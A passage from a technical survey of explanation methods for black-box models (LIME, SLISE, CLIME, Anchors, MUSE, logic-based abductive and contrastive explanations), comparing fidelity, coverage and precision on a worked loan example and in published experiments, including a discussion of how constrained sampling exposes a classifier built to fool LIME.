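BELLA was also tested on a model whose workings were known, an ordinary linear regression used in place of the black box. On average, it recovered 85% of the regression's five most important features. One equation could have explained all of that model's predictions exactly, so missing 15% is a noticeable loss. BELLA's removal of overlapping features may be partly responsible. BELLA can also be slow. On a dataset with 81 features, it took 242 seconds to produce an explanation, compared with 22 for LIME.

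BELLA needs a table of inputs and outputs but no access to the model, so it can explain either a model's predictions of house prices or the actual prices. Zhou's distinction between fidelity and accuracy applies here, and *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) measures the gap between the two with global linear surrogates. On medical insurance data, a linear surrogate accounted for 92% of the variance in a neural network's predictions but only 67% of the variance in actual costs. The network itself accounted for 87% of the variance in costs. The surrogate also predicted costs worse than a linear model trained directly on them, which accounted for 78%.

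Eshbaugh also trained a network on houses in middle-income areas and tested it on houses in the richest areas. The surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 in both, but the surrogate predicted prices less accurately than the network in the middle-income areas and more accurately in the richest ones. The fidelity score therefore did not show that the network had become less reliable in the richest areas.

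### When the samples could not be real

Like TREPAN's separate draws, LIME's independent switches and the uniform samples of Poyiadzi and colleagues could produce unemployed high earners in the loan population.

Björklund, Henelius and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining any black box model using real data*, illustrate how such samples can mislead. In their example, all the data lie along two parallel lines, one with the feature $x_2$ near −1 and the other with it near +1. Two models classify these data equally well, but their decision boundaries differ in the empty space between the lines. Uniform samples around a data point include points from that space, so $x_2$ may appear important in the explanation of one model but not the other, even though both models treat real inputs alike.

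Someone can also exploit this problem to hide a discriminatory model from LIME. Shrotri and colleagues describe such an attack, devised by Dylan Slack and others, in which the model first checks whether an input looks artificial. It uses a sensitive feature such as race for inputs that look real and a harmless feature for those that look artificial. Almost all of LIME's samples look artificial, so its explanations reflect the harmless behaviour. When Shrotri and colleagues tried this on data about reoffending, LIME ranked the harmless feature first in all 200 explanations.

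### Using only existing data

One remedy is to generate no new inputs. BELLA does this, and so does SLISE, the method that Björklund and colleagues propose. SLISE draws a line through the explained input and tries to make it match the model on as many existing data points as possible. The user sets a tolerance $\varepsilon$, and a point counts as a match if the line's value is within $\varepsilon$ of the model's output. SLISE minimises

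$$\sum_{i:\,|r_i| \le \varepsilon} \left(\frac{r_i^2}{n} - \varepsilon^2\right)$$

plus penalties on the coefficients, where $r_i$ is the line's error on point $i$ and $n$ is the number of points in the dataset. Each matching point lowers the sum by nearly $\varepsilon^2$, however closely it fits. Apart from the penalties, SLISE therefore maximises the number of matching points first, and the size of their errors matters only between lines that match equally many.

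SLISE's problem resembles the fixed-accuracy problem of Poyiadzi and colleagues, except that SLISE maximises coverage directly. A larger tolerance makes the explanation more general and less local. In their experiments, Björklund and colleagues choose the tolerance that brings the matching set closest to half the data.

The matching set can include distant points that happen to fit the line, so it is not a neighbourhood in the usual sense. This makes the coverage hard to use, because a new applicant cannot tell from her own features whether the explanation covers her. That depends on how the line's value compares with the model's output for her. With BELLA, she could at least check how far she is from the person whose prediction the equation explains.

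Björklund and colleagues prove that finding the best line is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. It is also hard to approximate. SLISE starts with a smoothed version of the problem that is easy to solve and gradually sharpens it, using each solution as the starting point for the next. This is practical, but the final line may not be the best one.

Relying on data lets the user change the question by changing the dataset. To find out how a network distinguishes handwritten 2s from 3s, she can give SLISE only images of 2s and 3s.

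The main drawback of using existing data is that it may contain too few relevant cases for a meaningful explanation. Shrotri and colleagues point out that this can happen when the dataset is unbalanced or the user is interested in a narrow group. They also cite evidence that explanations based on existing data are less robust than LIME's. However, BELLA was more robust than LIME in tests by Radulovic and colleagues, so robustness probably depends on the method.

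Correlated features are also difficult to separate in real data. Björklund and colleagues explain a random forest's prediction of a car's fuel efficiency, using data in which weight and engine size are correlated. They note that the lasso gives the more important of two correlated features the larger coefficient. A feature that the model uses may therefore get a coefficient of zero because a correlated feature has taken its place in the explanation.

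### Letting the user rule out impossible inputs

CLIME, a tool by Shrotri and colleagues, fits a linear model to artificial samples as LIME does, but lets the user restrict those samples with a logical formula. It samples uniformly, or almost uniformly, from the combinations that satisfy the formula.

They tested it on a bank's records of marketing calls, where the model predicts whether a client will open a term deposit. The rules included "a student is unmarried and under 35" and "if the bank has never contacted the client before, the outcome of the previous contact is unknown". For one client, adding the rules replaced two of the five most important features. Fidelity was 0.91 without the rules and 0.90 with them, so the score was no reason to prefer the realistic explanation.

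Narrowing the group made more difference than adding the rules. Shrotri and colleagues measured an average fidelity of 0.90 without rules and 0.89 with them, across 100 inputs and ten random forests. When they also restricted the samples to clients the bank had never contacted, fidelity rose to 0.98. The explanations stopped listing three features about previous contact, which have the same values for everyone in that group.

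The effect was larger on census data, where the model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. For men without a college degree, average fidelity was 0.68. It rose to 0.98 when Shrotri and colleagues narrowed the group to men with no recorded information about capital gains or losses. As with a smaller radius, fidelity improved because the explanation covered fewer cases, but here a reader can see from the rules whom it covers.

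Constraints also helped against the attack that hides a discriminatory model. Shrotri and colleagues limited how many features of a sample could differ from those of three real people similar to the person in question. With a limit of two, race was the top feature in 60% of CLIME's explanations. With a limit of five or more, the harmless feature came first almost every time. When they repeated the test on a model without the attack, the top features hardly changed with the limit, so a large change is a warning sign.

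CLIME can exclude an impossible combination only if someone has written a rule that covers it. The rules also don't account for how common each permitted combination is. Under uniform sampling, a rare combination counts as much as a common one, so a fidelity of 0.98 over the permitted combinations need not mean that the explanation matches the model for 98% of actual clients.

CLIME measures fidelity more carefully than LIME. It estimates the share of all permitted combinations on which the linear model and the black box agree, and the user chooses the maximum relative error and the confidence that the estimate stays within it. CLIME stops early if fidelity is too low for the user to consider it useful. Estimating fidelity this way avoids the problem in IBEX's spam example, where a perfect score was based on four emails.

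### Limits on any simple explanation

A better method might improve fidelity, simplicity and coverage together, but some limits apply to every method. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, derives some of them using Kolmogorov complexity $K(f)$, the length of the shortest computer program that gives the same outputs as a model $f$. Rao proves that an explanation $g$ with complexity well below $K(f)$ must differ from $f$ on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, the shortest program for $g$ would also be a program for $f$, so $K(f)$ could not be larger than $K(g)$.

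A network with millions of parameters might compute only a simple rule, such as "a job and no past default", in which case $K(f)$ is small and a short explanation can be perfect. A lender can't use the theorem to find out whether her model is this simple, because no algorithm can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. The theorem also guarantees only one error, which could be on an input that never occurs.

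Rao also claims that the average error over the data distribution must be above zero. This is false if the model is complex only on impossible inputs, because a simple explanation can then match it on every real input. A simple explanation can therefore be exact for real inputs even when no simple explanation is exact for all inputs.

Rao bounds the number of errors by considering a model that assigns yes or no at random to every combination of $n$ yes/no features. Listing its outputs takes $2^n$ bits. Rao's counting argument shows that an explanation up to about 18% of that length will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. Rao claims the same for any explanation even slightly shorter than the full list, which is too strong, since an explanation could list 90% of the outputs and be wrong only among the remaining 10%. Trained models are not random, so this is a worst case.

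Many models are smooth, meaning that a small change in the input can cause only a limited change in the output. Rao assumes that the output changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance and that every feature lies between 0 and 1. One can then divide the input space into small cubes and give one output for each. If $L$ is 1 and the allowed error is 0.1, two features require 64 cubes and ten features require about a trillion. This is an upper limit on the necessary complexity, and some smooth models need far less. A linear model with ten features, for example, needs only ten coefficients and a constant.

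Rao argues that local explanations can be simpler, starting from the fact that an error bound that holds everywhere also holds in each neighbourhood. The best local explanation of a given complexity is therefore never worse than the best global one, assuming that error means the largest error in the region.

Rao also claims that the complexity of a local explanation grows only with the logarithm of $Lr/\delta$, where $r$ is the radius of the neighbourhood and $\delta$ is the allowed error. The proof works when $r$ is at most $\delta/L$, because the output then changes so little within the neighbourhood that a single number is accurate enough. For larger neighbourhoods, Rao divides the region into small parts and describes a program that returns the right value for each, but does not count the program length needed to store those values.

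The case that Rao does prove is not very helpful to a user. "Everyone close to you gets a score of about 0.7" is accurate and simple, but it mentions no features. It is empty in the same way as "always refuse" in a sphere that lies on one side of the boundary. An explanation that says which features matter has to cover a region where the output changes, and the proof doesn't show that such an explanation will be simple.

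The definition of a global explanation also implies a limit on local ones, known as a no-free-lunch result. If every linear explanation of a model has an error of at least $d$ somewhere, then one that fits very closely in one neighbourhood must have an error of at least $d$ in another. For the model $x^3 - x$, the line with slope −0.85 is off by only 0.05 at $x = 0.5$, but by 7.7 at $x = 2$. The line with slope 1.40 is off by 1.08 and 3.2 at the same points. Neither is better everywhere, so choosing between them requires deciding which inputs matter. The result assumes that the model isn't linear, and it applies only when the same explanation is used for all inputs.

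A method can get around this by changing the explanation from one input to the next, as LIME does when it fits a new surrogate for each person. Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues point out in *Explanations Go Linear* that fitting a surrogate each time is slow, and that the results can be unstable and depend heavily on settings. Their alternative, ILLUME, trains one neural network that produces a table of weights $W(x)$ for each input $x$. These weights convert the input's features into a new set of features, and a single global surrogate makes predictions from those. If the surrogate is linear, combining its coefficients with $W(x)$ gives a linear explanation in terms of the original features.

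ILLUME doesn't need to sample a neighbourhood for each explanation, and its training encourages similar inputs to have similar weights. Each explanation can be short, but the network that produces the weights is not simple. A user who wants to know how the explanation would differ for someone else has to run the network again. By Rao's theorem, if the network and the surrogate together match a complex model on every input, they cannot be much simpler than the model, even if each person sees only a few coefficients.

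## If-then rules: precision, coverage and length

Unlike one of LIME's explanations, an if-then rule shows the reader where it stops applying, because an input either meets its conditions or doesn't. LIME's creators used this property in a later method, which they described in *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018). An anchor is a rule for one input such that, as long as the rule's conditions hold, changing the other features hardly ever changes the model's output.

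"Anchors: High-Precision Model-Agnostic Explanations" gives the example of a neural network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The network classifies "This movie is not bad" as positive, and LIME's explanation gives the word "not" a positive weight. A reader might then expect "not" to make other reviews more likely to be classified as positive, but the network treats "not good" as negative. The anchor for the first review requires both "not" and "bad", so a reader can see that it doesn't apply to a review with only one of these words.

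### How Anchors scores a rule

Let $x$ be the input to explain, $f$ the model and $D$ a distribution of altered inputs. A rule $A$ has two scores:

$$\text{prec}(A) = \Pr_{z \sim D(z \mid A)}[f(z) = f(x)] \qquad\qquad \text{cov}(A) = \Pr_{z \sim D}[A(z) = 1]$$

Coverage is the share of all inputs that meet the rule's conditions. Precision is the share of those inputs that get the same output as $x$, so it is fidelity measured only where the rule applies. In the first section, we treated "approve if no default" as a complete imitation of the loan model. As an anchor, it applies only to people without a default and implies nothing about anyone else.

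Anchors looks for the rule with the highest coverage that satisfies

$$\Pr[\text{prec}(A) \geq \tau] \geq 1 - \delta$$

Ribeiro and colleagues set the threshold $\tau$ to 0.95 and $\delta$ to 0.05. The objective includes the outer probability because the method estimates precision from samples, and the estimate could be wrong. *MAnchors* (2025), which speeds up the method by reusing earlier rules, keeps the same objective. The objective does not include length, but removing a condition can never reduce coverage, so the search tends to favour short rules.

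The threshold determines how much fidelity the method can give up for generality. For a loan applicant with a job, a low income and no past default, the rule "no default" covers half of the real combinations but is right for only two-thirds of those. It therefore fails a threshold of 0.95, and the anchor is "job and no default", which covers a third of the combinations. If the lender lowered the threshold to 0.6, "no default" would become the anchor because it covers more combinations. The explanation would be shorter and more general, but wrong for one in three of the combinations it covers.

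A threshold of 0.95 is also less demanding when one output is very common. If a lender refuses 96% of applicants, a rule with no conditions has a precision of 0.96 for any refusal and covers everyone. Under the definition, this rule is the best possible anchor, though the applicant learns nothing from it. Ribeiro and colleagues trained their models for tabular data on balanced versions of the datasets, which should prevent this problem.

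### Precision depends on the sampled inputs

The table gives scores for five approval rules in the loan example. The last column is for a method that draws each feature separately, at its frequency in the real population: two-thirds of people have a job, a third have a high income and half have no default.

| Rule for approval | Conditions | Coverage, real inputs | Precision, real inputs | Precision, features drawn separately |
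|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| High income | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| No default | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Job and no default | 2 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| High income and no default | 2 | 1/6 | 1 | 2/3 |

The rule "high income and no default" has no exceptions among real applicants because every high earner has a job. When the features vary independently, a third of the people the rule covers are unemployed, and the model rejects them. The rule's precision falls from 1 to 2/3, although neither the rule nor the model has changed. A precision score, like a fidelity score, therefore means little unless the reader knows which inputs it was measured on.

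For tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues fix the features named in the rule and draw the other features together from one row of a validation dataset. If they can draw from any row, the effect on the income rule is the same as with separate draws, because the job status comes from a random applicant. Drawing the other features together keeps them consistent with each other, but not with the fixed features. If the method used only rows that already satisfied the income rule, the rule's precision would be 1.

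For text, the method makes samples by replacing words outside the rule with similar words of the same part of speech, so the sentences stay coherent. For images, it keeps the patches named in the rule and superimposes another picture on the rest. Ribeiro and colleagues admit that these images are quite unrealistic, but they revealed behaviour that real photographs would hardly ever have tested. One network that recognises dog breeds was over 90% confident that some of the images showed a beagle, even when the animal had a human body or was underwater.

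### Searching for a rule

An input with 12 features has 4,096 possible anchors, and the number doubles with each extra feature. The simplest search that Ribeiro and colleagues describe starts with an empty rule. At each step it adds the condition that gives the highest precision, and it stops when the rule passes the precision threshold.

For an employed high earner with no default, the empty rule has a precision of 1/3 on real inputs. Adding "no default" raises it to 2/3, more than either of the other conditions would. Adding either "job" or "high income" then raises it to 1. A search that ranks rules only by precision scores these two rules equally, so it might return the income rule, which covers half as many people as the job rule and includes a feature that the model doesn't use.

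Ribeiro and colleagues therefore use a beam search, which keeps up to ten candidates at each step and returns the anchor with the highest coverage it finds. In the loan example, it would return "job and no default". The search also drops any candidate that covers less than the best anchor found so far, since adding conditions can't increase coverage. It always ends because a rule that lists every feature of the input is an anchor, though such a rule is nearly useless.

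The method estimates each candidate rule's precision by querying the model, and it treats the choice of rule as a multi-armed bandit problem to keep the number of samples low. In the version that selects a single rule, the algorithm samples from the rule that looks best and from the alternative that could still turn out to be better. It stops when the alternative's possible advantage in precision falls below a tolerance, which was 0.1 in the experiments. Explanations took between a few seconds and a few minutes.

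### Tests with simulated and real users

Ribeiro and colleagues first simulated users who apply an explanation to new cases. They trained three models on each of three datasets, which covered income, reoffending after prison and loan repayment. Across the nine models, anchors had an average precision of 93.4% to 99.7% on test data, compared with 65.7% to 81.0% for LIME's explanations when the simulated user applied them to every case.

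Two of the nine averages for anchors were below 95%, both on the reoffending data. The method's guarantee is about altered samples and allows for some failures, so these results don't contradict it. But users can't assume that the same threshold holds for real cases.

The high precision came with low coverage. The average anchor covered between 1.1% and 28.6% of test cases, depending on the model. To compare the methods at equal precision, Ribeiro and colleagues let a simulated LIME user predict only when the linear model gave a high enough probability, and they tuned the cut-off using the test data, which a real user could not do. With this advantage, LIME covered more cases than anchors for five of the nine models and fewer for the other four.

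Showing people several anchors can make up for how few cases each one covers. For one model of reoffending, a single anchor covered 4.8% of cases on average, but ten anchors chosen to cover as many different cases as possible together covered about 50%.

The study with real users had 26 participants, who had all taken or were taking a machine learning course. They looked at ten predictions without explanations and then predicted the model's output for ten random cases. They predicted ten more after seeing one explanation and another ten after seeing a second. Each participant used anchors for one dataset and LIME for the other. They were to answer only if very confident and otherwise choose "I don't know". The table shows how often they answered and how often those answers were right.

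| Dataset | Explanations seen | Cases answered | Correct when answered | Seconds per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | None | 79.6% | 54.8% | 29.8 |
| Income | One from LIME | 89.2% | 68.3% | 28.5 |
| Income | One anchor | 43.1% | 100.0% | 13.0 |
| Income | Two from LIME | 78.5% | 89.9% | 37.8 |
| Income | Two anchors | 62.3% | 87.4% | 10.5 |
| Reoffending | None | 63.5% | 83.1% | 35.7 |
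| Reoffending | One from LIME | 55.4% | 98.1% | 24.6 |
| Reoffending | One anchor | 24.6% | 97.8% | 14.4 |
| Reoffending | Two from LIME | 63.1% | 72.9% | 24.4 |
| Reoffending | Two anchors | 45.4% | 95.8% | 19.2 |

Anchors made people faster and usually more precise, but also more likely to answer "I don't know". Multiplying precision by coverage gives roughly the share of all cases that users got right. After one explanation on the income data, LIME users were right on about 61% of all cases and wrong on 28%, while anchor users were right on 43% and wrong on none. Anchors are clearly better if a wrong prediction is much worse than "I don't know", but LIME did better if the two are equally bad.

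On the reoffending data, users who saw one LIME explanation were slightly more precise than those who saw one anchor, and they gave more than twice as many answers. But LIME users became much less precise after seeing a second explanation, perhaps because they had trouble combining two sets of weights. Many participants said anchors were easier to apply than LIME's weights, especially with several explanations.

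Ribeiro and colleagues also tested a model that answers questions about pictures. With anchors, participants were right 93.0% of the time on one picture and 98.9% on the other, compared with 57.5% and 76.3% with LIME. They again answered about half as often with anchors as with LIME. In a poll, 21 of the 26 participants preferred anchors.

On the income data, participants who saw one anchor answered 43% of cases, though the average anchor in the simulations for that dataset covered only 8% to 11%. They may have seen broader anchors than average, or they may have learned something from the predictions they saw beforehand.

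### Narrow rules near a decision boundary

Anchors can become long when an input is close to the decision boundary. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a man whom a model predicts to earn over $50,000 with a probability of only 0.57. His anchor sets conditions on nine of the twelve features in the data, including his country, race, age range and occupation. He can learn little from it except that he is near the boundary, and it applies to few other people. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that LIME may be preferable here because its weights show which features push the prediction each way.

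Requiring more precision has a similar effect for other inputs. In tests on 100 cases, *ReasonX* (2026) found that raising Anchors' required precision made its rules longer and reduced their coverage. The ReasonX method takes its rules from a decision tree that approximates the model. These rules were more precise and covered more data than Anchors' rules, but were longer on average. ReasonX was also 10 to 100 times faster because it didn't have to query the model during each search.

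ReasonX didn't return a rule for every case, however, while Anchors did. When the required precision rose, the average coverage of ReasonX's rules also rose, which its developers attribute to the method returning fewer rules. A method can raise its average coverage by leaving out the hard cases near the boundary, so a comparison of coverage should also report how many cases got no rule.

Mullins (2019), in *Identifying the Most Explainable Classifier*, compares whole models by the size of such regions. His explanation for an input is a ball that contains the input, not necessarily at its centre, and in which the model always gives the same output. Coverage at that input is the radius of the largest such ball, or infinity if there are balls of every size. He summarises a model by the lowest and highest coverage across all inputs, which he calls pointwise coverage.

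Mullins proves that a model has infinite coverage at every input off the decision boundary if and only if it is a linear classifier with two classes. Such a classifier has infinite coverage because, for any point, the centre of the ball can move straight away from the flat boundary while the radius grows at the same rate. The ball can then grow without limit while still containing the point and staying on its side of the boundary.

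For the other direction, suppose a point lies in arbitrarily large balls that all belong to its class. Mullins shows that these balls together contain a half-space (everything on one side of a plane) with the point on its edge. Half-spaces from different classes can't overlap, so they must face in opposite directions with parallel edges. This leaves room for only two classes, with a flat boundary between them.

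The result matches the intuition that linear models are easy to explain, but it depends on using balls. An anchor gives a range for each feature, which makes a box. Suppose a model approves applicants when the sum of two scores is above zero, and the scores follow independent normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The rule "both scores are above 0" is always right and covers 25% of applicants. For an applicant whose scores are 2 and just over −2, the widest rule that is always right requires the first score to be at least about 2 and the second to be at least about −2. That rule covers only about 2% of applicants, even though this applicant, like every other, has infinite coverage in Mullins's sense.

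A radius also depends on the units. Measuring income in dollars instead of thousands of dollars changes which points are close together, as Mullins acknowledges. The lowest coverage also can't rank many ordinary models. If a class has a right-angled corner, as the regions of a decision tree often do, points closer to the corner fit only in smaller balls, and their coverage falls towards zero. A tree with four branches can therefore have the same lowest coverage as one with four thousand.

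### Rules with no exception in the data

Another way to choose a rule is to require that it agree with the model's prediction on every case it covers in a dataset. Cynthia Rudin and Yaron Shaposhnik proposed rules of this kind in 2023. Among the rules that pass, their method looks for the one with the fewest conditions or the widest support, meaning the most cases covered.

Artificial inputs can cause problems for rules as well as for linear surrogates. *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)* reports that when two other methods, LORE and EXPLAN, grew decision trees from generated samples, the trees developed "phantom branches" containing only those samples. These branches made the trees larger and produced rules that applied to no real cases. LUX learns mainly from clusters of real data instead.

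But a dataset can lack a real exception by chance. Suppose a lender has only 12 past applicants, drawn at random from the six combinations. There is an 11% chance that none of them is an unemployed person with no default. In that case, "approve if no default" has no exception in the data and covers the same people as "approve if job and no default". A search for wide support would rank the two rules equally, and a search for few conditions would choose the wrong one. With 50 applicants, the chance is about one in 9,000.

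The number of cases a rule covers matters even to someone who doesn't care about generality, because it limits how confident they can be in the rule's precision. If someone picks a rule in advance and it then covers 59 random cases without an exception, they can be 95% confident that its precision is at least 95%. This calculation is too optimistic if a search picked the rule because it had no exceptions. A rule with 90% precision has a 12% chance of having no exceptions in 20 cases, so about 12 out of 100 such rules would look perfect, and the search could return any of them. Testing the chosen rule on fresh data would solve this problem.

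More data can't reveal exceptions that never occur in the population. The rule "high income and no default" would hold for any number of real applicants, even though the model would refuse an unemployed high earner, because the population contains none. Ruling out such exceptions requires logical methods that prove a rule holds for all possible inputs.

Radulovic, Bifet and Suchanek (2021), in *Confident Interpretations of Black Box Classifiers*, allow some exceptions and count them in the score. Their method, STACI, preceded their work on BELLA. Télécom Paris lists STACI's four criteria as fidelity, low complexity, generality and confidence. Confidence means that all the cases an explanation covers have the same label, which is close to what Ribeiro and colleagues call precision.

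STACI needs a separate score for fidelity, which concerns only the case being explained, because it takes its rules from decision trees fitted to the whole dataset. A rule from such a tree could match the model's output for 95% of the people it covers but not for the applicant who asked. An anchor can't have this problem, since it always gives the model's output for the input it explains.

STACI trains several trees, each designed to overestimate one class. In the loan model, for example, the rule "Approve if no default, otherwise refuse" overestimates approvals. Only two-thirds of its approvals are correct, but all of its refusals are, so its refusals make good explanations. For each case, STACI can choose the tree whose explanation scores best on the four criteria. The published code, dig-team's *STACI*, lets the user cap the length of the rules and reports what share of the data each explanation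 covers.

The researchers also ran a user study with real and synthetic explanations, and report that people preferred the ones that met these criteria. This preference supports showing such rules to users, but it doesn't show that people can use the rules to predict the model's output, which the Anchors study measured.

### Several rules at once

Someone who wants to understand several decisions may collect more than one anchor, and the anchors can conflict. Ribeiro and colleagues considered this possible but unlikely. If two anchors with different outputs each cover 20% of inputs and are right about at least 95% of those, they can overlap on at most 2% of all inputs, because every input in the overlap is an exception to one of the rules.

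*On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) repeated the original experiments on the income, reoffending and loan data and found such conflicts for every dataset and model. They were often most common for logistic regression and least common for random forests, which the paper suggests is because anchors are better when the model predicts better. The shape of the decision boundary could also explain the difference. Random forests split on single features, as if-then rules do, while LUX's examples show that rules describe a sloping linear boundary badly.

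Some conflicts involve only impossible inputs. In the loan population, "approve if high income and no default" and "refuse if no job" both have a precision of 1, but they give different answers for an unemployed high earner with no default. No real applicant fits that description, so the lender would never see the conflict, but a program that compares the two rules' conditions would report it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that Anchors remains a common baseline for testing other explanation methods, so it would be useful for these tests to count conflicts on real inputs separately from conflicts on impossible ones.

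A method can reduce conflicts by choosing all the rules together. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models*, do this with a system called MUSE, which produces a global explanation in two levels. The outer conditions define a group, such as patients who smoke and don't exercise, and the inner rules describe how the model treats people in that group. MUSE scores a set of rules in three ways:

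- For fidelity, it counts the cases in which a rule gives a different label from the model.
- For lack of ambiguity, it counts how often rules overlap and how many cases at least one rule covers.
- For simplicity, it counts the conditions and the features that appear at both levels. It also limits the number of rules, the number of groups and the length of any one set of conditions. The limits were 20, 5 and 7 in the experiments.

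Without the reward for coverage, a set with no rules would score perfectly, because it has no disagreements, overlaps or conditions.

These scores can conflict in the loan model. In the table, as in MUSE, anyone not covered by a rule gets the most common output among the uncovered cases, which here is a refusal. With this default, all three rule sets match the model on every real applicant.

| Rule set | Conditions | Combinations covered | Combinations covered twice |
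|---|---|---|---|
| Approve if job and no default | 2 | 2 of 6 | 0 |
| Approve if job and no default; refuse if no job; refuse if default | 4 | 6 of 6 | 1 |
| Approve if job and no default; refuse if default; refuse if no job and no default | 5 | 6 of 6 | 0 |

In the second set, two rules cover an unemployed person with a past default. Both rules lead to refusal, so they don't contradict each other, but MUSE still counts an overlap because she gets two separate reasons. The third set removes the overlap by adding a condition, but then she learns only about the default and not about the job.

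MUSE combines the scores into a weighted sum. Finding the set of rules with the highest sum is NP-hard, so MUSE uses a local search that guarantees roughly a fifth of the best possible total. This guarantee is weak because each penalty enters the sum as a large constant minus the penalty, so a set with no rules would score well above a fifth of the best total unless coverage has a very large weight.

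The experiments are better evidence that MUSE works. Lakkaraju and colleagues explained a neural network that predicts depression, using records of about 33,000 people. MUSE reached about 80% fidelity with an average of 10 conditions per rule, while the other methods needed at least 20 to match that. Its advantage was smaller when they counted rules instead, and an earlier method, Interpretable Decision Sets (IDS), did about as well. The rules from both methods covered 95% to 98% of cases, with an overlap of 1% to 2%.

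They also gave 33 people an explanation from one of three methods and asked them five questions about how the model would treat certain patients. People using MUSE got 94.5% right and took 160 seconds per question on average, compared with 89.2% and 231 seconds for IDS. People using a decision list, in which each rule applies only if no earlier rule does, got 83.7% right and took 369 seconds. Another 11 people, who saw versions of MUSE's explanation with groups chosen to suit each question, got 98.3% right and took 78 seconds. The samples were small. The researchers also marked answers against the explanation instead of the network, so the results show only how easy the rules were to read.

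Characteristic rules run in the opposite direction, from an output to the features common among cases with that output. *Explaining Predictions by Characteristic Rules* (Alkhatib, Boström and Vazirgiannis, 2024) introduces CEGA, which finds these rules by collecting many local explanations and looking for features that often appear with each class. Across 20 datasets, CEGA had about the same fidelity as Anchors with far fewer rules. GLocalX, which merges local rules into more general ones, also produced fewer rules than Anchors, but its fidelity was significantly lower.

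A rule's direction changes what a confidence of 100% means. The confidence of a characteristic rule is the share of people with the rule's output who meet its conditions. In the loan population, no one the model approves has a past default, so "approved applicants have no default" has a confidence of 100%. But an applicant with no default can't conclude that she will be approved, because the model approves only two-thirds of such people. The rule "refused applicants have a low income" has a confidence of 75%, although the model never uses income.

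## Logical explanations when some inputs are impossible

Logic-based methods try to prove that a rule has no exceptions. They translate the model into formulas and use a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy formulas, to look for an input that meets the rule's conditions but gets a different output. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the rule holds for every combination of feature values.

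*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) motivates this approach with an explanation that was consistent with both a refused loan application and an approved one, so it could not be a sufficient reason for either decision.

### Abductive and contrastive explanations

An abductive explanation explains why a model gave a particular output, using a set of feature values that guarantees that output whatever values the other features take. A contrastive explanation explains why the model didn't give a different output, using a set of features that could be changed to alter the output while the rest stay the same. It doesn't include the new values for those features, so it is less specific than advice on how to change the output. Both kinds of set must be minimal, meaning that no member can be removed without breaking the definition.

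Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, defines both formally. Let $f$ be the model, $v$ the input to explain, $\mathbb{F}$ the set of all combinations of feature values, $S$ a set of features and $\bar{S}$ the remaining features. The features in $S$ suffice for the output if

$$\forall x \in \mathbb{F}: \; x_S = v_S \;\rightarrow\; f(x) = f(v)$$

and changing them can alter the output if

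$$\exists x \in \mathbb{F}: \; x_{\bar{S}} = v_{\bar{S}} \;\wedge\; f(x) \neq f(v)$$

An abductive explanation is a set that meets the first condition and has no smaller subset that does. A contrastive explanation is defined the same way, using the second condition. If the model predicts a number, two outputs count as the same when they differ by no more than a chosen amount.

An approved loan applicant has a job, a high income and no past default. When all eight combinations of these features are considered, her only abductive explanation is "job, no default". She has two contrastive explanations, "job" and "default", since changing either would lead to a refusal. Every abductive explanation shares a feature with every contrastive one. Otherwise, one could change the output by changing the contrastive features while keeping the abductive ones fixed, but fixing the abductive features is supposed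 to guarantee the output.

The usual way to find an abductive explanation is to start with all the input's features and try removing them one at a time. After each removal, a solver searches for a counterexample, and if it finds one, the feature is put back. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha, 2026) does this in polynomial time for linear classifiers, using linear programming. For neural networks, it uses mixed-integer programming, with a yes/no variable for each hidden neuron to show whether that neuron is off.

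In general, checking that a set of features suffices is co-NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast for every model. Marques-Silva argues in the 2022 survey that this worst case is rarely a problem in practice, because modern solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables. But the solver needs a full description of the model, which the model's owner may want to keep secret.

This can help even when the model is readable. Suppose a decision tree for the loan model tests income first, then job and default on both branches. The path for our applicant includes "high income", but her abductive explanation leaves it out because income makes no difference to the decision.

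### Excluding impossible inputs

The guarantee covers all eight combinations, including unemployed high earners, so a reason may contain a feature only because of people who don't exist. Adding constraints that describe the possible inputs avoids this. In the loan population, the constraint is "anyone with a high income has a job", and the solver ignores any counterexample that violates it.

The table shows the effect on our applicant's explanations, for the original model and for a stricter one that also demands a high income.

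| Model approves | Inputs considered | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job and no default | All eight | Job, no default | Job; default |
| Job and no default | Six real | Job, no default; high income, no default | Job and income together; default |
| Job, high income and no default | All eight | Job, high income, no default | Job; income; default |
| Job, high income and no default | Six real | High income, no default | Income; default |

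If a high income implies a job, no applicant can be an unemployed high earner. That was the only counterexample to "high income, no default" in the original model, so this reason now suffices. In the stricter model, the same constraint shortens the reason from three features to two.

Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, prove that every abductive explanation over the whole input space contains one that suffices under the constraints. Excluding impossible inputs can only remove counterexamples, so an explanation that sufficed over the whole space still suffices, but it may include features that are no longer needed.

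Contrastive explanations can instead grow or disappear, because the changes they describe must lead to a possible input. Our applicant can't lose her job and keep her high income, so in the original model the explanation "job" becomes "job and income". In the stricter model, "job" disappears because losing the income is enough for a refusal.

Realism therefore tends to make the answer to "why?" simpler and the answer to "why not?" longer. But the simpler answer can leave out part of the model. An auditor reading "high income, no default" would not learn that the stricter model also checks whether the applicant has a job. Unlike the three-feature reason, the shorter one can also fail when an impossible input reaches the model by mistake. If a clerk forgets to record a high earner's job, the stricter model will refuse her even though she meets both conditions in the shorter reason.

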